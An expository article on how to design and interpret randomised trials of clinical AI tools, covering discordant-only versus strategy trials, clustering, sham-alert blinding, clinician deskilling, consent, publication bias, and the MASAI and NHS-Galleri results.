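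The main analysis covered only women who had followed their assignment to skip chemotherapy, rather than comparing these two arms. The researchers checked whether the proportion of these women free of distant spread after five years was clearly above 92%. It was 94.7%, with a confidence interval of 92.5% to 96.2%, so the trial met its own standard. But when the researchers later compared the randomised arms, 92.0% of women assigned chemotherapy were free of distant spread after eight years, against 89.4% of those assigned to skip it (hazard ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.92).

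MINDACT therefore showed that a low genomic result is prognostic, because women who had one did well without chemotherapy. It did not show that chemotherapy had no effect on them, since the benefit was 2.6 women in every 100, which a patient has to weigh against the treatment's harms. *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* puts the risks of severe heart failure and acute leukaemia at about 0.5% each. In women over 50 with hormone-sensitive, HER2-negative cancer, the benefit was only 0.2 percentage points. In younger women it was 5 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 10.4. As in TAILORx, chemotherapy may have worked in younger women partly by suppressing their ovaries. MINDACT gives no randomised evidence on whether chemotherapy helped women with two high results, because all of them were supposed to have it.

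To test a model this way, a clinician would first record a decision without seeing the model's output. If the model's advice differed, researchers would choose at random which to follow. The trial could also compare an old and a new version of a model. Researchers may then be able to reuse earlier trial results for patients on whom the versions agree.

Researchers should analyse cases where the model recommends more treatment than the doctor would give separately from cases where it recommends less. MINDACT's researchers, for example, analysed women with high clinical but low genomic risk as a separate group. A model might be right when it recommends more treatment and wrong when it recommends less, and the benefit and harm could then cancel out in a single average.

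Planning is harder than in an ordinary trial. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* notes that researchers have to make assumptions about how accurate the tests are, how common the disease is, and how well treatment works in people with correct and incorrect diagnoses.

Recruitment may be difficult too. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* points out that staff know the results disagree when they ask a patient to join, which could affect who takes part and how doctors treat them. Patients with discordant results may also differ from other patients, so the trial's findings may not apply to those others. A further problem with testing a model is that the trial asks doctors to act against a judgement they have just written down. Women and doctors in MINDACT could accept randomization because nobody knew whether clinical or genomic risk was the better guide.

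### Why diluting the effect is so expensive

The attraction of this design is its size. Suppose a model changes the care of 10% of patients and cuts their rate of bad outcomes from 20% to 10%. The other 90% have a rate of 15% with or without the model. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of bad outcomes in the two arms, the usual approximation for the number of patients needed is:

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

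The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. Their sum is 2.80, which squared is about 7.85.

A trial that randomises only the discordant patients compares rates of 20% and 10%. It needs about 196 patients in each arm (7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.10²), or about 390 in all. Because one patient in ten is discordant, the researchers have to screen about 3,900.

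In a strategy trial, the rate in the control arm is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 15% = 15.5%. In the arm with the model it is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 15% = 14.5%. The difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1, so the formula gives a required sample size of 7.85 × (0.131 + 0.124) / 0.01², or about 20,000 patients per arm and 40,000 in all.

The term in square brackets has hardly changed, so almost all of the increase comes from the bottom of the fraction, where the difference is squared. Chance variation in a trial's result shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients. To detect a difference a tenth as large, researchers need a tenth of the variation, so they need 100 times as many patients. Screening requires a much smaller increase, because the number of patients screened rises only tenfold when one in ten is discordant.

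| Share of patients whose care the model changes | Strategy trial: patients randomised | Discordant-only trial: patients screened | Discordant-only trial: patients randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,600 | 780 | 390 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 390 |
| 10% | 40,000 | 3,900 | 390 |
| 5% | 160,000 | 7,800 | 390 |

If a model changes care for half of all patients, the strategy trial is small enough that its other advantages may justify choosing it. If the model changes care for only 5%, the trial is too large for most research budgets. Researchers can estimate this percentage in advance by running the model in silent mode and counting how often its advice differs from what doctors do.

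Dilution affects any trial in which some patients do not follow their assigned treatment. TAILORx's designers expected 5% of women in the middle range not to follow theirs, but about 12% did not. If 12% in each arm switch, the difference between the arms falls to 1 − 0.12 − 0.12, or 76% of its full size, and the trial needs 1/0.76² = 1.73 times as many patients. Sparano and colleagues report making the randomised group 73% larger than full adherence would have required.

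### Effects on everyone else

The calculation assumes that the model has no effect on the 90% of patients for whom it agrees with the doctor. This assumption is reasonable for a test such as Prosigna, which reports one number and leads to one decision about chemotherapy, but much less so for software that clinicians use all day.

Suppose that reading and dismissing the model's output takes doctors so much time that bad outcomes among the other 90% rise from 15% to 16.1%. That adds one bad outcome per 100 patients overall, which cancels the benefit. A discordant-only trial would still find that the model halves bad outcomes in the patients it randomised, but a strategy trial would correctly find no benefit for the hospital as a whole.

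Software can also bring benefits in cases where it doesn't change the decision. Most women who have a mammogram do not have cancer, and software-supported reading and reading by two radiologists will usually both clear them. If the software makes the second radiologist unnecessary, almost all the time saved comes from these cases, and a trial that randomised only women on whom the two methods disagree would not measure it.

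A discordant-only trial estimates what happens when doctors obey the model, but in ordinary care they can overrule it. If they ignored half of its advice regardless of whether it was right, the model would change the care of 5% of patients instead of 10%, and the benefit would halve. If they mostly ignored the bad advice, patients could do better than under strict obedience. Doctors may also respond in ways nobody planned. For example, practices mostly used PRISM to print lists, and emergency admissions went up.

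Large strategy trials are easier to run when researchers can collect outcomes from routine records, as they did for the 230,099 patients in the PRISM trial. A model that can affect only one treatment decision, such as one that reads biopsy slides, may not need such a large trial.

Researchers could also combine the two designs by randomising 3,900 patients to care with or without the model and running it silently in the control arm, much as OPTIMA tested its control-arm tumours. If doctors in both arms recorded their own decision before any output appeared, the researchers could identify the discordant patients, about 195 in each arm. Comparing these two groups would have the same power as a discordant-only trial, provided that doctors followed the model's advice. However, doctors with the model might put less thought into a first decision that the software will soon check, and the discordant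 patients in the two arms would then no longer be alike.

The other 3,500 patients would give little information about effects elsewhere. The margin of error on the difference in their rate of bad outcomes would be about 2.4 points either way, so the trial could easily miss the 1.1-point rise that would cancel the benefit.

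## Who should be randomised, and can clinicians be blinded?

Randomisation makes the arms of a trial comparable at the moment of assignment. When a tool works through clinicians, many problems can still arise afterwards, because clinicians differ and usually know that the software is being tested.

### Biases that arise after assignment

Genin and Grote point out that patients of a more skilled doctor tend to do better with or without software, and that doctors also differ in how they respond to the software's advice. They discuss a 2020 study of skin cancer diagnosis in which less experienced doctors tended to accept the model's suggestion even when it contradicted a diagnosis they felt sure of, and benefited significantly. Experienced doctors tended to change their minds only when they were unsure, and gained little. On the rare occasions when they gave up a confident diagnosis for the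 model's, the switch tended to be a mistake. A trial with mostly junior doctors in the software arm would therefore overestimate the benefit for doctors in general, and one with mostly senior doctors might find almost no effect.

Random assignment does not reliably even out differences between clinicians, because trials of software often have many patients but few clinicians. Of the seven early randomised trials that Genin and Grote review, five involved between four and eight clinicians. If a trial randomly assigns six doctors, three of them senior, to two arms of three, the senior doctors can never be split evenly. Of the 20 possible assignments, 2 put all the senior doctors in the same arm and the other 18 split them two to one.

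Doctors working without the software may try to beat it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Researchers call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. Genin and Grote think this rivalry is more likely when software offers an opinion than when it works like a stopwatch or a blood pressure monitor. Attitudes can also bias a trial in the tool's favour, because doctors who are enthusiastic about the software may try harder when they have it.

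Finally, a tool can cause patients to be dropped from its own arm. The system for diabetic eye disease that worked poorly in bad lighting in Thailand rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, and staff asked those patients to come back another day. That study was not a randomised trial, but a hypothetical trial shows how such rejections can bias a result. Each arm has 500 patients from well-equipped clinics, 10% of whom will lose some sight, and 500 from poorly equipped clinics, 20% of whom will. The software has no effect on anybody's sight, but it rejects 4% of the images from the first group and 40% from the second. If the researchers drop the rejected patients, 108 of the remaining 780 lose some sight. That is 13.8%, against 15% in the control arm, so the software wrongly appears to protect sight. An intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the arm to which they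 were randomised, avoids this error.

### Patients, clinicians or hospitals?

If researchers randomise patients without fixing who treats them, the more experienced doctors may see more patients from one arm. Genin and Grote prefer to assign each patient to a doctor first, then randomise the pair to care with or without the software. Every doctor then works in both arms and serves as her own control. *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT* describes a trial with a similar effect, in which the software turned off automatically for a random half of the scans and showed a disclaimer instead.

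The drawback is contamination, which happens when the intervention influences care in the control arm. A doctor who has read the software's advice on 30 patients with fever may treat the next one differently even when the software is off. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, because the same person could not realistically switch between working with and without the advice.

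Randomising clinicians reduced contamination but did not remove it. A configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control arm access to the software, and 306 consultations involved more than one clinical officer, for example because of a shift change. The researchers left 254 consultations out of the main analysis because they could not be sure which kind of care the patient had received. The clinics also contributed patients unevenly to the two arms. One supplied 24 patients to the control arm and 329 to the software arm, while another supplied 585 to the control arm and 90 to the software arm. Treatment failed slightly more often with the software (2.2% against 2.0%), but after adjustment for clinic and clinician the odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77). Either result could be due to chance, but the reversal shows how much the findings of such a trial can depend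 on the adjustment.

Randomising clinicians also takes more patients. One clinician's patients tend to have similar outcomes, because they share her habits and skill, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of somebody new. Researchers describe this resemblance with the intracluster correlation r, which is 0 if patients of the same clinician are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all have the same outcome. With m patients per clinician, the number of patients has to rise by a factor called the design effect:

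Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each outcome has variance σ² and the outcomes of any two patients of the same clinician have correlation r, the average over m patients has variance σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)r]. Here σ²/m is the variance for unrelated patients, and the factor in brackets is the design effect. For 50 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The table shows how this changes a trial that would need 1,000 patients with individual randomisation.

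| Patients per clinician | Design effect (r = 0.05) | Patients needed | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 1,450 | 145 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 3,450 | 69 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 5,950 | 60 |
| 500 | 25.95 | 25,950 | 52 |

Adding patients per clinician soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.05, one clinician's patients never provide more information than 20 independent patients, so this trial needs more than 50 clinicians however many patients each one treats. If the early trials with six clinicians had randomised the clinicians, they could not have provided more information than 120 independent patients. These limits depend on the correlation, which is a guess. At 0.01, the design effect for 50 patients per clinician would be only 1.49.

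Contamination also increases the number of patients a trial needs. If a third of the tool's benefit leaks into the control arm, the difference between the arms shrinks to two thirds, and a trial that randomises patients needs 1/(2/3)² = 2.25 times as many as it would without contamination. That is still fewer than the 3.45 times as many that randomising clinicians requires. The two designs would need the same number only if about 46% of the benefit leaked. But a contaminated trial underestimates the effect no matter how many patients it enrols, whereas a large enough clustered trial gives the right answer on average. Randomising patients is therefore attractive for an early check on whether a tool has any effect, and randomising clinicians is better for measuring the size of that effect.

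Some tools affect everyone on a ward, for example because their alerts take nurses away from other patients. Researchers then have to randomise wards or whole hospitals. Patients of the same hospital usually resemble one another less than patients of the same doctor, but a hospital has many more patients than a doctor. With 500 patients per hospital, even a within-hospital correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of 6.

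In a stepped-wedge trial, all hospitals start without the tool and switch to it in a random order. The PRISM trial in Wales used this design. The design suits a health service that has already decided to introduce the software, because every hospital eventually gets it. But more hospitals have the tool at the end of the trial than at the beginning, so researchers have to separate its effect from other changes during the trial, such as the payment scheme in Wales.

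Researchers can also randomise days. A trial at eye clinics in Bangladesh randomly selected the days on which a model's result would determine whether a patient went on to a specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* reports that clinic staff learned the assignment from an email just before the day's clinic began, and that the specialists did not know it. The late notice matters because a receptionist who knew in advance which days had the software could book the difficult patients for those days.

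### Sham alerts and other ways to blind

Blinding means that people in a trial do not know which arm a patient is in. In *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried blinding with software that marks suspicious areas on a screen, although this seems impossible because the doctor can see the marks. The software looks for polyps during colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

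The alerts appeared on a second monitor that only a senior endoscopist, acting as observer, could see. The observer used a laser pointer to show each alert to the colleague doing the examination. In the control arm, a sham system produced alerts on bubbles, faeces, undigested debris and folds in the bowel wall. The detection rate was 34% with the real software and 28% with the sham (odds ratio 1.36, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79). The researchers excluded 24 patients from each arm after randomisation. Counting all of them as having no adenoma lowers the rates only slightly, to 32.5% and 26.3%.

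Genin and Grote object that the control arm was worse than ordinary care. Its endoscopists had to look at a stream of false alerts, so the trial compared the tool with "algorithmic sabotage" instead of with no help, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. They also think it exposed patients to unnecessary risk. The objection is sound, but nobody knows how large the distortion was. A false alert on a bubble is easy to dismiss, and having a senior colleague watching may have made the endoscopists in both arms more careful than usual. Separating these influences would have required a third group examined in the ordinary way.

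One alternative they suggest is to have a human helper in another room produce the control arm's alerts, so that the endoscopist never knows whether they come from a person or a machine. This kind of blinding can work. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists received reports, written by either a junior colleague or a model, on stored scans. They identified the source correctly in 26.8% of cases and wrongly in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest. He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) also ran a blinded, randomised comparison of AI with sonographers, the staff who perform ultrasound scans, in assessing how well the heart works. A helper who has to respond within a second during a colonoscopy would be harder to disguise. The design also addresses a different question, whether software is better than a human assistant, which few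 hospitals provide.

Genin and Grote therefore propose adding a third arm in which endoscopists get no help. It would show whether the software is better than ordinary care, but these endoscopists would know they had no help, so the most useful comparison would again be unblinded. The third arm would also increase the number of patients by half. It would be useful mainly for showing how much having a helper and being observed change behaviour on their own.

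Their other proposal is to switch on the software for every patient but randomly vary how much it helps, for example by reducing the number of alerts. This could exaggerate the tool's benefit as much as the sham does, because all the doctors would expect help and might search less carefully. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected significantly less when they expected support from software. A doctor who relies on alerts that researchers have secretly reduced might do worse than one who knows she has no software.

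A newer trial uses a better sham. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned trial of software that looks for aneurysms, weak bulges in brain arteries, in 6,450 patients at 25 Chinese hospitals. The sham model finds almost no aneurysms (sensitivity 2%, against 93% for the real one) but raises false alarms about as often (specificity 80% against 79%). A junior radiologist first reads the scan alone, and the software then shows only suggestions that differ from her reading.

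Most suggestions in both arms will be wrong, which should help with blinding. Among 1,000 patients, about 120 have an aneurysm, and the researchers expect radiologists using the sham to miss about 42 of these. The real model could point out at most about 39 of those 42, and would also raise roughly 185 false alarms in patients without one.

Shi and colleagues also addressed the criticism that sham software can worsen clinicians' performance. In an earlier experiment, 28 radiologists' performance with the sham was non-inferior to their performance without any software, with a margin of 5 percentage points. This improves on the colonoscopy trial, but the sham could still have lowered sensitivity by a few points, and Shi and colleagues expect the real software to raise it by only 10.

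Blinding clinicians is worthwhile if researchers want to know whether the model's information helps. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software wants to know its full effect, including any extra confidence or carelessness that comes from doctors knowing they have it. An unblinded trial measures that effect if doctors behave in the trial as they will later. Blinding the people who judge the outcomes is much easier and useful in either case.

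### Do clinicians change as they use the tool?

Doctors may behave differently after a trial than during it. In the first weeks they are still learning what the software is good at, and they may be unusually alert because it is new. Later they may start to ignore it or depend on it.

Budzyń and colleagues looked for signs that endoscopists had come to depend on polyp-detecting software at four Polish centres that introduced it in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the date determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

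| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without software | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without software | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with software | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without software fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed this. After the software was introduced, detection with it was about 3 points higher than without it, but about 3 points lower than before. A trial that compared only the two later groups would therefore have shown a gain. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the gains in other colonoscopy trials may arise partly because exposure to the software had lowered detection in the control arms. If so, contamination can also make a tool look better than it is, and randomising doctor-patient pairs would not prevent this, because every doctor would still work both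 with and without the software.

The study can't establish that the software caused the fall in detection rates, because the researchers did not randomise when each centre received it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection of the bowel took. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change. All four centres introduced the software within three weeks of one another, so any other change that winter would have affected them all at about the same time. A stepped-wedge design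 with several months between the starting dates would have made the software's effect easier to isolate.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their skills to other tasks instead of losing them. If software reliably spots polyps, endoscopists can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. The letter's authors say this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the software off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

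Later work has not found a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced endoscopists, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. This final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between the endoscopists.

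This contradicts the Polish result less directly than it seems to, because the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using the software when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Polish ones were still alternating between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once endoscopists stop using the software. Their estimate is also imprecise. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

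*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied one Japanese centre for three years, with detection software in half of the examination rooms. Adenoma detection without the software did not decline, and endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls these results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. The researchers acknowledge in their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that endoscopists worked with and without the software throughout, which makes it hard to separate its direct effect from skills they gained by using it.

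These studies give several reasons to run trials for months instead of weeks. Researchers should measure each clinician's performance before anyone uses the tool, report the effect month by month, and keep a comparison group of clinicians who never use it. They could also have clinicians in the software arm work some sessions without the tool, to measure what they can still do alone.

Such a test would have to be large. Detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22% with 80% power takes about 810 unaided colonoscopies in each arm if their results are independent. If each endoscopist performs 50, and results from the same endoscopist have a correlation of 0.05, it takes about 2,800, or 56 endoscopists in each arm. Measuring everyone's performance beforehand would reduce the number. Genin and Grote also warn that junior doctors who always have the software may never become experts.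 That could take years to appear, longer than most trials could run.

### When is it fair to randomise, and who has to consent?

Randomisation means that some patients will get whichever treatment turns out to be worse. The usual justification is equipoise, genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. A model's high accuracy on stored data does not remove that uncertainty, because an accurate tool can still fail to help patients. It can therefore be fair for a hospital to randomise patients even if the model's developers are sure it works.

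Equipoise has to hold between the arms that patients actually enter. A sham that distracts the doctor is likely to be worse than ordinary care, so a trial that uses a sham needs evidence that it is harmless. The aneurysm trial has that evidence, but it requires the hospitals to switch off any other aneurysm software until recruitment ends. If that software helps, some patients in the sham arm will be worse off than they would have been without the trial.

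Researchers differ widely in whom they ask for consent. The aneurysm trial asks every patient for written consent. The Polish trial had ethics approval to waive patients' consent, because the device was already approved, the risk was small, and colonoscopy with or without it was routine care. *Pragmatic clinical research informed consent and clinical equipoise* suggests that equipoise could help decide which medical practices need more demanding consent. This seems a sensible way to think about a waiver, because if both arms are ordinary care and experts can't say which is better, a patient loses little by not being asked. The hospital can still put up a notice and let people opt out.

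Hiding the model from doctors and patients is harder to defend. *AI-driven early detection of severe influenza in Jiangsu, China* describes a plan in which doctors in the control arm do not know that the model exists. Patients sign a consent form for "a study to improve influenza diagnosis" that doesn't mention AI. This protects the blinding, but patients who might object to a model influencing their care never get the chance to do so. Drug trials solve the same problem by telling everyone that they may get either the drug or a placebo. Researchers could likewise tell patients and doctors that software may or may not contribute to the diagnosis, without saying in which cases it does.

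Clinicians are also subjects of these trials, since researchers record their decisions and sometimes their mistakes. The Norwegian endoscopists consented to the use of their data. In the Kenyan trial, 570 consultations involved clinical officers who had not consented, because staff changed shifts and patients chose whom to see. When researchers randomise a whole hospital, neither patients nor staff can easily avoid the tool, even if they can refuse the use of their data. Someone then has to agree on their behalf, and an ethics committee is better placed to do that than the managers who bought the software.

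## What have the randomised trials shown so far?

Most published randomised trials of machine-learning tools report that the tool worked. But these trials are a small part of the research on such tools, and few of them measured whether patients lived longer or felt better.

Yadav and Gupta cite *A quantitative analysis of global AI medical studies* (2026), which classified 4,667 studies. Only 2.4%, about 112, were randomised trials, and 88.2% were preclinical. Cancer was the subject of 32.5% of the studies but only 10.6% of the randomised trials, so about 1 in 130 cancer studies was a randomised trial, compared with 1 in 31 of the rest, even though other fields want to copy cancer research's trial methods. Part of the gap may come from classification, since colonoscopy software looks for growths that can become bowel cancer, but trials of it may count as gastroenterology.

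*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 trials, published between January 2018 and November 2023, in which a clinical team used a machine-learning tool while managing patients' care. In 65 of them, the tool did significantly better than its comparator on the primary endpoint, the trial's main outcome. It was non-inferior in another five, so 70 of the 86 trials (81%) had a favourable result.

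| What the primary endpoint measured | Trials | Favourable | No significant effect | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance, such as polyps found | 46 | 35 | 10 | 1 |
| Management of care, such as time with blood sugar in range | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Patients' behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Clinicians' decisions | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 86 | 70 | 15 | 1 |

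Detection trials were no more likely to succeed than the others, so their large number does not explain the 81% success rate. But it does limit what that rate shows about benefit to patients. In more than half of the trials, success meant that clinicians found more or measured better, and an accurate tool can make this possible without improving patients' health.

### Why the success rate is probably too high

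Researchers and journals tend to prefer successes, and this alone could produce the figure. Suppose researchers complete 200 trials, 90 of them favourable. If 70 of the favourable trials and 16 of the others reach a journal, a reviewer will find 86 trials with a success rate of 81%, when the true rate is 45%. Nobody knows the real numbers. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found 627 trials of AI tools on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, and could readily match only nine to a publication. Some of the others were still running and some may have been hard to match, so this doesn't measure how many failures went unpublished, but there could be many.

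The trials are also small. Half of them had 359 patients or fewer in the final analysis, not much more than the median of 294 in the 41 trials that *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* had counted by 2022. In a trial with 180 patients in each arm, testing software that truly raises a detection rate from 30% to 36%, the difference between the arms would typically vary by about 5 percentage points through chance. The result would be statistically significant only if the observed gain were nearly 10 points or more. About 23% of such trials would reach significance, and all of those would report a gain at least 1.6 times the true one.

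If four in five small trials succeed, the tools have large effects, many failed trials are missing, or the trials favour the tools in some way. Large effects are plausible for some endpoints. For example, comparing the number of minutes a patient's blood pressure stays too low during an operation takes far fewer patients than comparing a yes-or-no outcome. But a review of 39 earlier trials, *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, also gives reason to suspect the other two explanations. According to *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, which summarises the review, 76.9% of those trials favoured the tool, and only 20.5% had a low overall risk of bias.

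Of the 16 unfavourable trials in the review by Han and colleagues, eight reported a significant improvement on a secondary endpoint, an outcome that researchers measure in addition to the main one. One of the eight tested software for diagnosing childhood cataracts that did significantly worse than clinicians on the primary endpoint. With ten independent secondary endpoints, a useless tool has a 22% chance of showing at least one significant improvement. The rate among these trials was 50%, so some of the improvements may be real, but the trials can't show which.

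Finally, many of the 86 trials resemble one another. Gastroenterology accounted for 37 of them. Four groups ran 24 of those 37 trials: Wuhan University and the companies Wision AI, Medtronic and Fujifilm. A company's trial of its own product can be sound, but these 24 used similar software and similar endpoints, so they are closer to repetitions of a few experiments than to 24 separate tests of machine learning in medicine.

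### Breast screening with fewer readings

MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, avoids several of these weaknesses because it was very large and its endpoint was interval cancers. Reading with the software was non-inferior to standard double reading, with a margin of 20%.

Much of the publicity described a different result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases" and 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. These counts are correct, but a difference of 11 is well within the range of chance. The difference between two counts of rare events typically varies by about the square root of their sum from one repetition of a trial to the next. Here that is √(82 + 93), or about 13, which is more than the observed difference.

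*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the difference in interval cancers between the two arms of the MASAI trial. If the software had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear in about 41% of such trials. By the sample-size formula used for strategy trials, confirming a 12% reduction would take about 600,000 women in each arm, more than ten times as many as MASAI had.

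The same caution applies to the kinds of cancer that appeared between screening rounds.

| Interval cancers | With software | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Larger than 2 cm, or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Other than luminal A, the least aggressive subtype | 43 | 59 |

All four rows favour the software, which is encouraging, but the last three mostly count the same women in different ways, so they are not independent evidence. By the square-root rule, none of the differences reaches the usual standard of significance, and the researchers report them only as descriptive.

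The clearest difference was in sensitivity, which was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both arms. The higher sensitivity is less direct evidence that the software is better than two radiologists than it appears, because researchers cannot count cancers that nobody ever finds. They calculate sensitivity in a screening trial by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers.

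The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, which matches the 29% increase in detection that Lund University reports. If the software had found those 338 cancers without preventing any interval cancers over the next two years, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. That rise is about two thirds of the actual improvement.

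The software arm had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers, a net difference of 65. Some of these 65 may be dangerous tumours that the software caught early and a later screening round would otherwise have found. Others may be overdiagnosed. Lund University describes most of the extra cancers as small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which fits either explanation. A lower detection rate in the software arm at later rounds would point towards earlier diagnosis.

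For a screening service, the most important result is that radiologists in the software arm did 44% less reading. If standard practice takes 200 readings per 100 women, the software arm needed 112, so about 88 of every 100 examinations had one reader instead of two. A country that is short of breast radiologists could reasonably accept software that frees this much time and keeps any rise in interval cancers below 20%. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started using the software.

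MASAI can't show how much of the result came from using the score to choose the number of readers and how much from marking suspicious areas. A hospital that bought only the marking function, or used the score to skip human reading altogether, would be using the tool in a way that MASAI did not test.

### A blood test that missed its main goal

The NHS-Galleri trial tested a model that uses blood instead of images. The Galleri test is meant for people without symptoms and examines methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA fragments in the blood. A trained classifier uses the pattern to judge whether a tumour is shedding some of these fragments and, if so, where in the body it probably is.

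About 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 joined the trial in England. One arm had the Galleri test every year for three years as well as ordinary cancer screening, and the other had ordinary screening alone. According to the trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Does screening with the Galleri test in the NHS reduce the likelihood* (2021), everybody gave blood at each visit so that participants would not know which arm they were in, but the laboratory tested only one arm's samples and stored the rest. People learned their arm only if their test was positive.

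The primary endpoint was the number of cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV. Stage describes how far a cancer has spread, and stage IV usually means it has reached distant organs. The researchers planned their tests in a fixed order, beginning with 12 types of cancer that cause many deaths, then all types except prostate cancer, then all types. Formal testing would end at the first comparison that failed, which kept the overall risk of a false positive from rising above 5%.

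The first step failed. GRAIL (2026), which makes the test and funded the trial, published the results by screening round. The table gives the diagnosis rate in the tested arm divided by the rate in the control arm for the 12 types, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Stages III and IV together | Stage IV alone |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 1.19 (0.98 to 1.43) | 0.91 (0.71 to 1.18) |
| Second round | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17) | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.06) |
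| Third round | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) |
| Whole trial | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) | 0.86 (0.744 to 0.998) |

Reports of the trial give several figures for the fall in stage IV cancers, all from this last column. The 14% is for the whole trial. The 9%, 22% and 26% are for the three rounds, and "greater than 20%" leaves out the first. There is a case for leaving out the first round, because it picks up cancers that have been growing for years, some of which had reached stage IV before the first blood test. GRAIL argues that the later rounds are a better guide to a permanent annual programme, but people joining such a programme would also go through a first round, with its extra diagnoses.

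The improvement from round to round could also be due to chance. The third-round ratio divided by the first is 0.81, with a confidence interval of about 0.57 to 1.17 by a rough calculation from the published intervals.

### How stage IV can fall while late-stage cancer does not

A cancer that the test catches at stage III instead of stage IV still counts towards the primary endpoint. Suppose the control arm has 100 stage III and 100 stage IV cancers. In the tested arm, the test catches 14 cancers at stage III that would otherwise have been found at stage IV. It also finds 6 stage III cancers that doctors would otherwise have diagnosed only after follow-up ended. The tested arm then has 120 stage III and 86 stage IV cancers. That is 14% fewer stage IV cancers than in the control arm, but 3% more stage III and IV cancers combined (206 against 200). The trial found these ratios, although the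 real mixture of causes is unknown.

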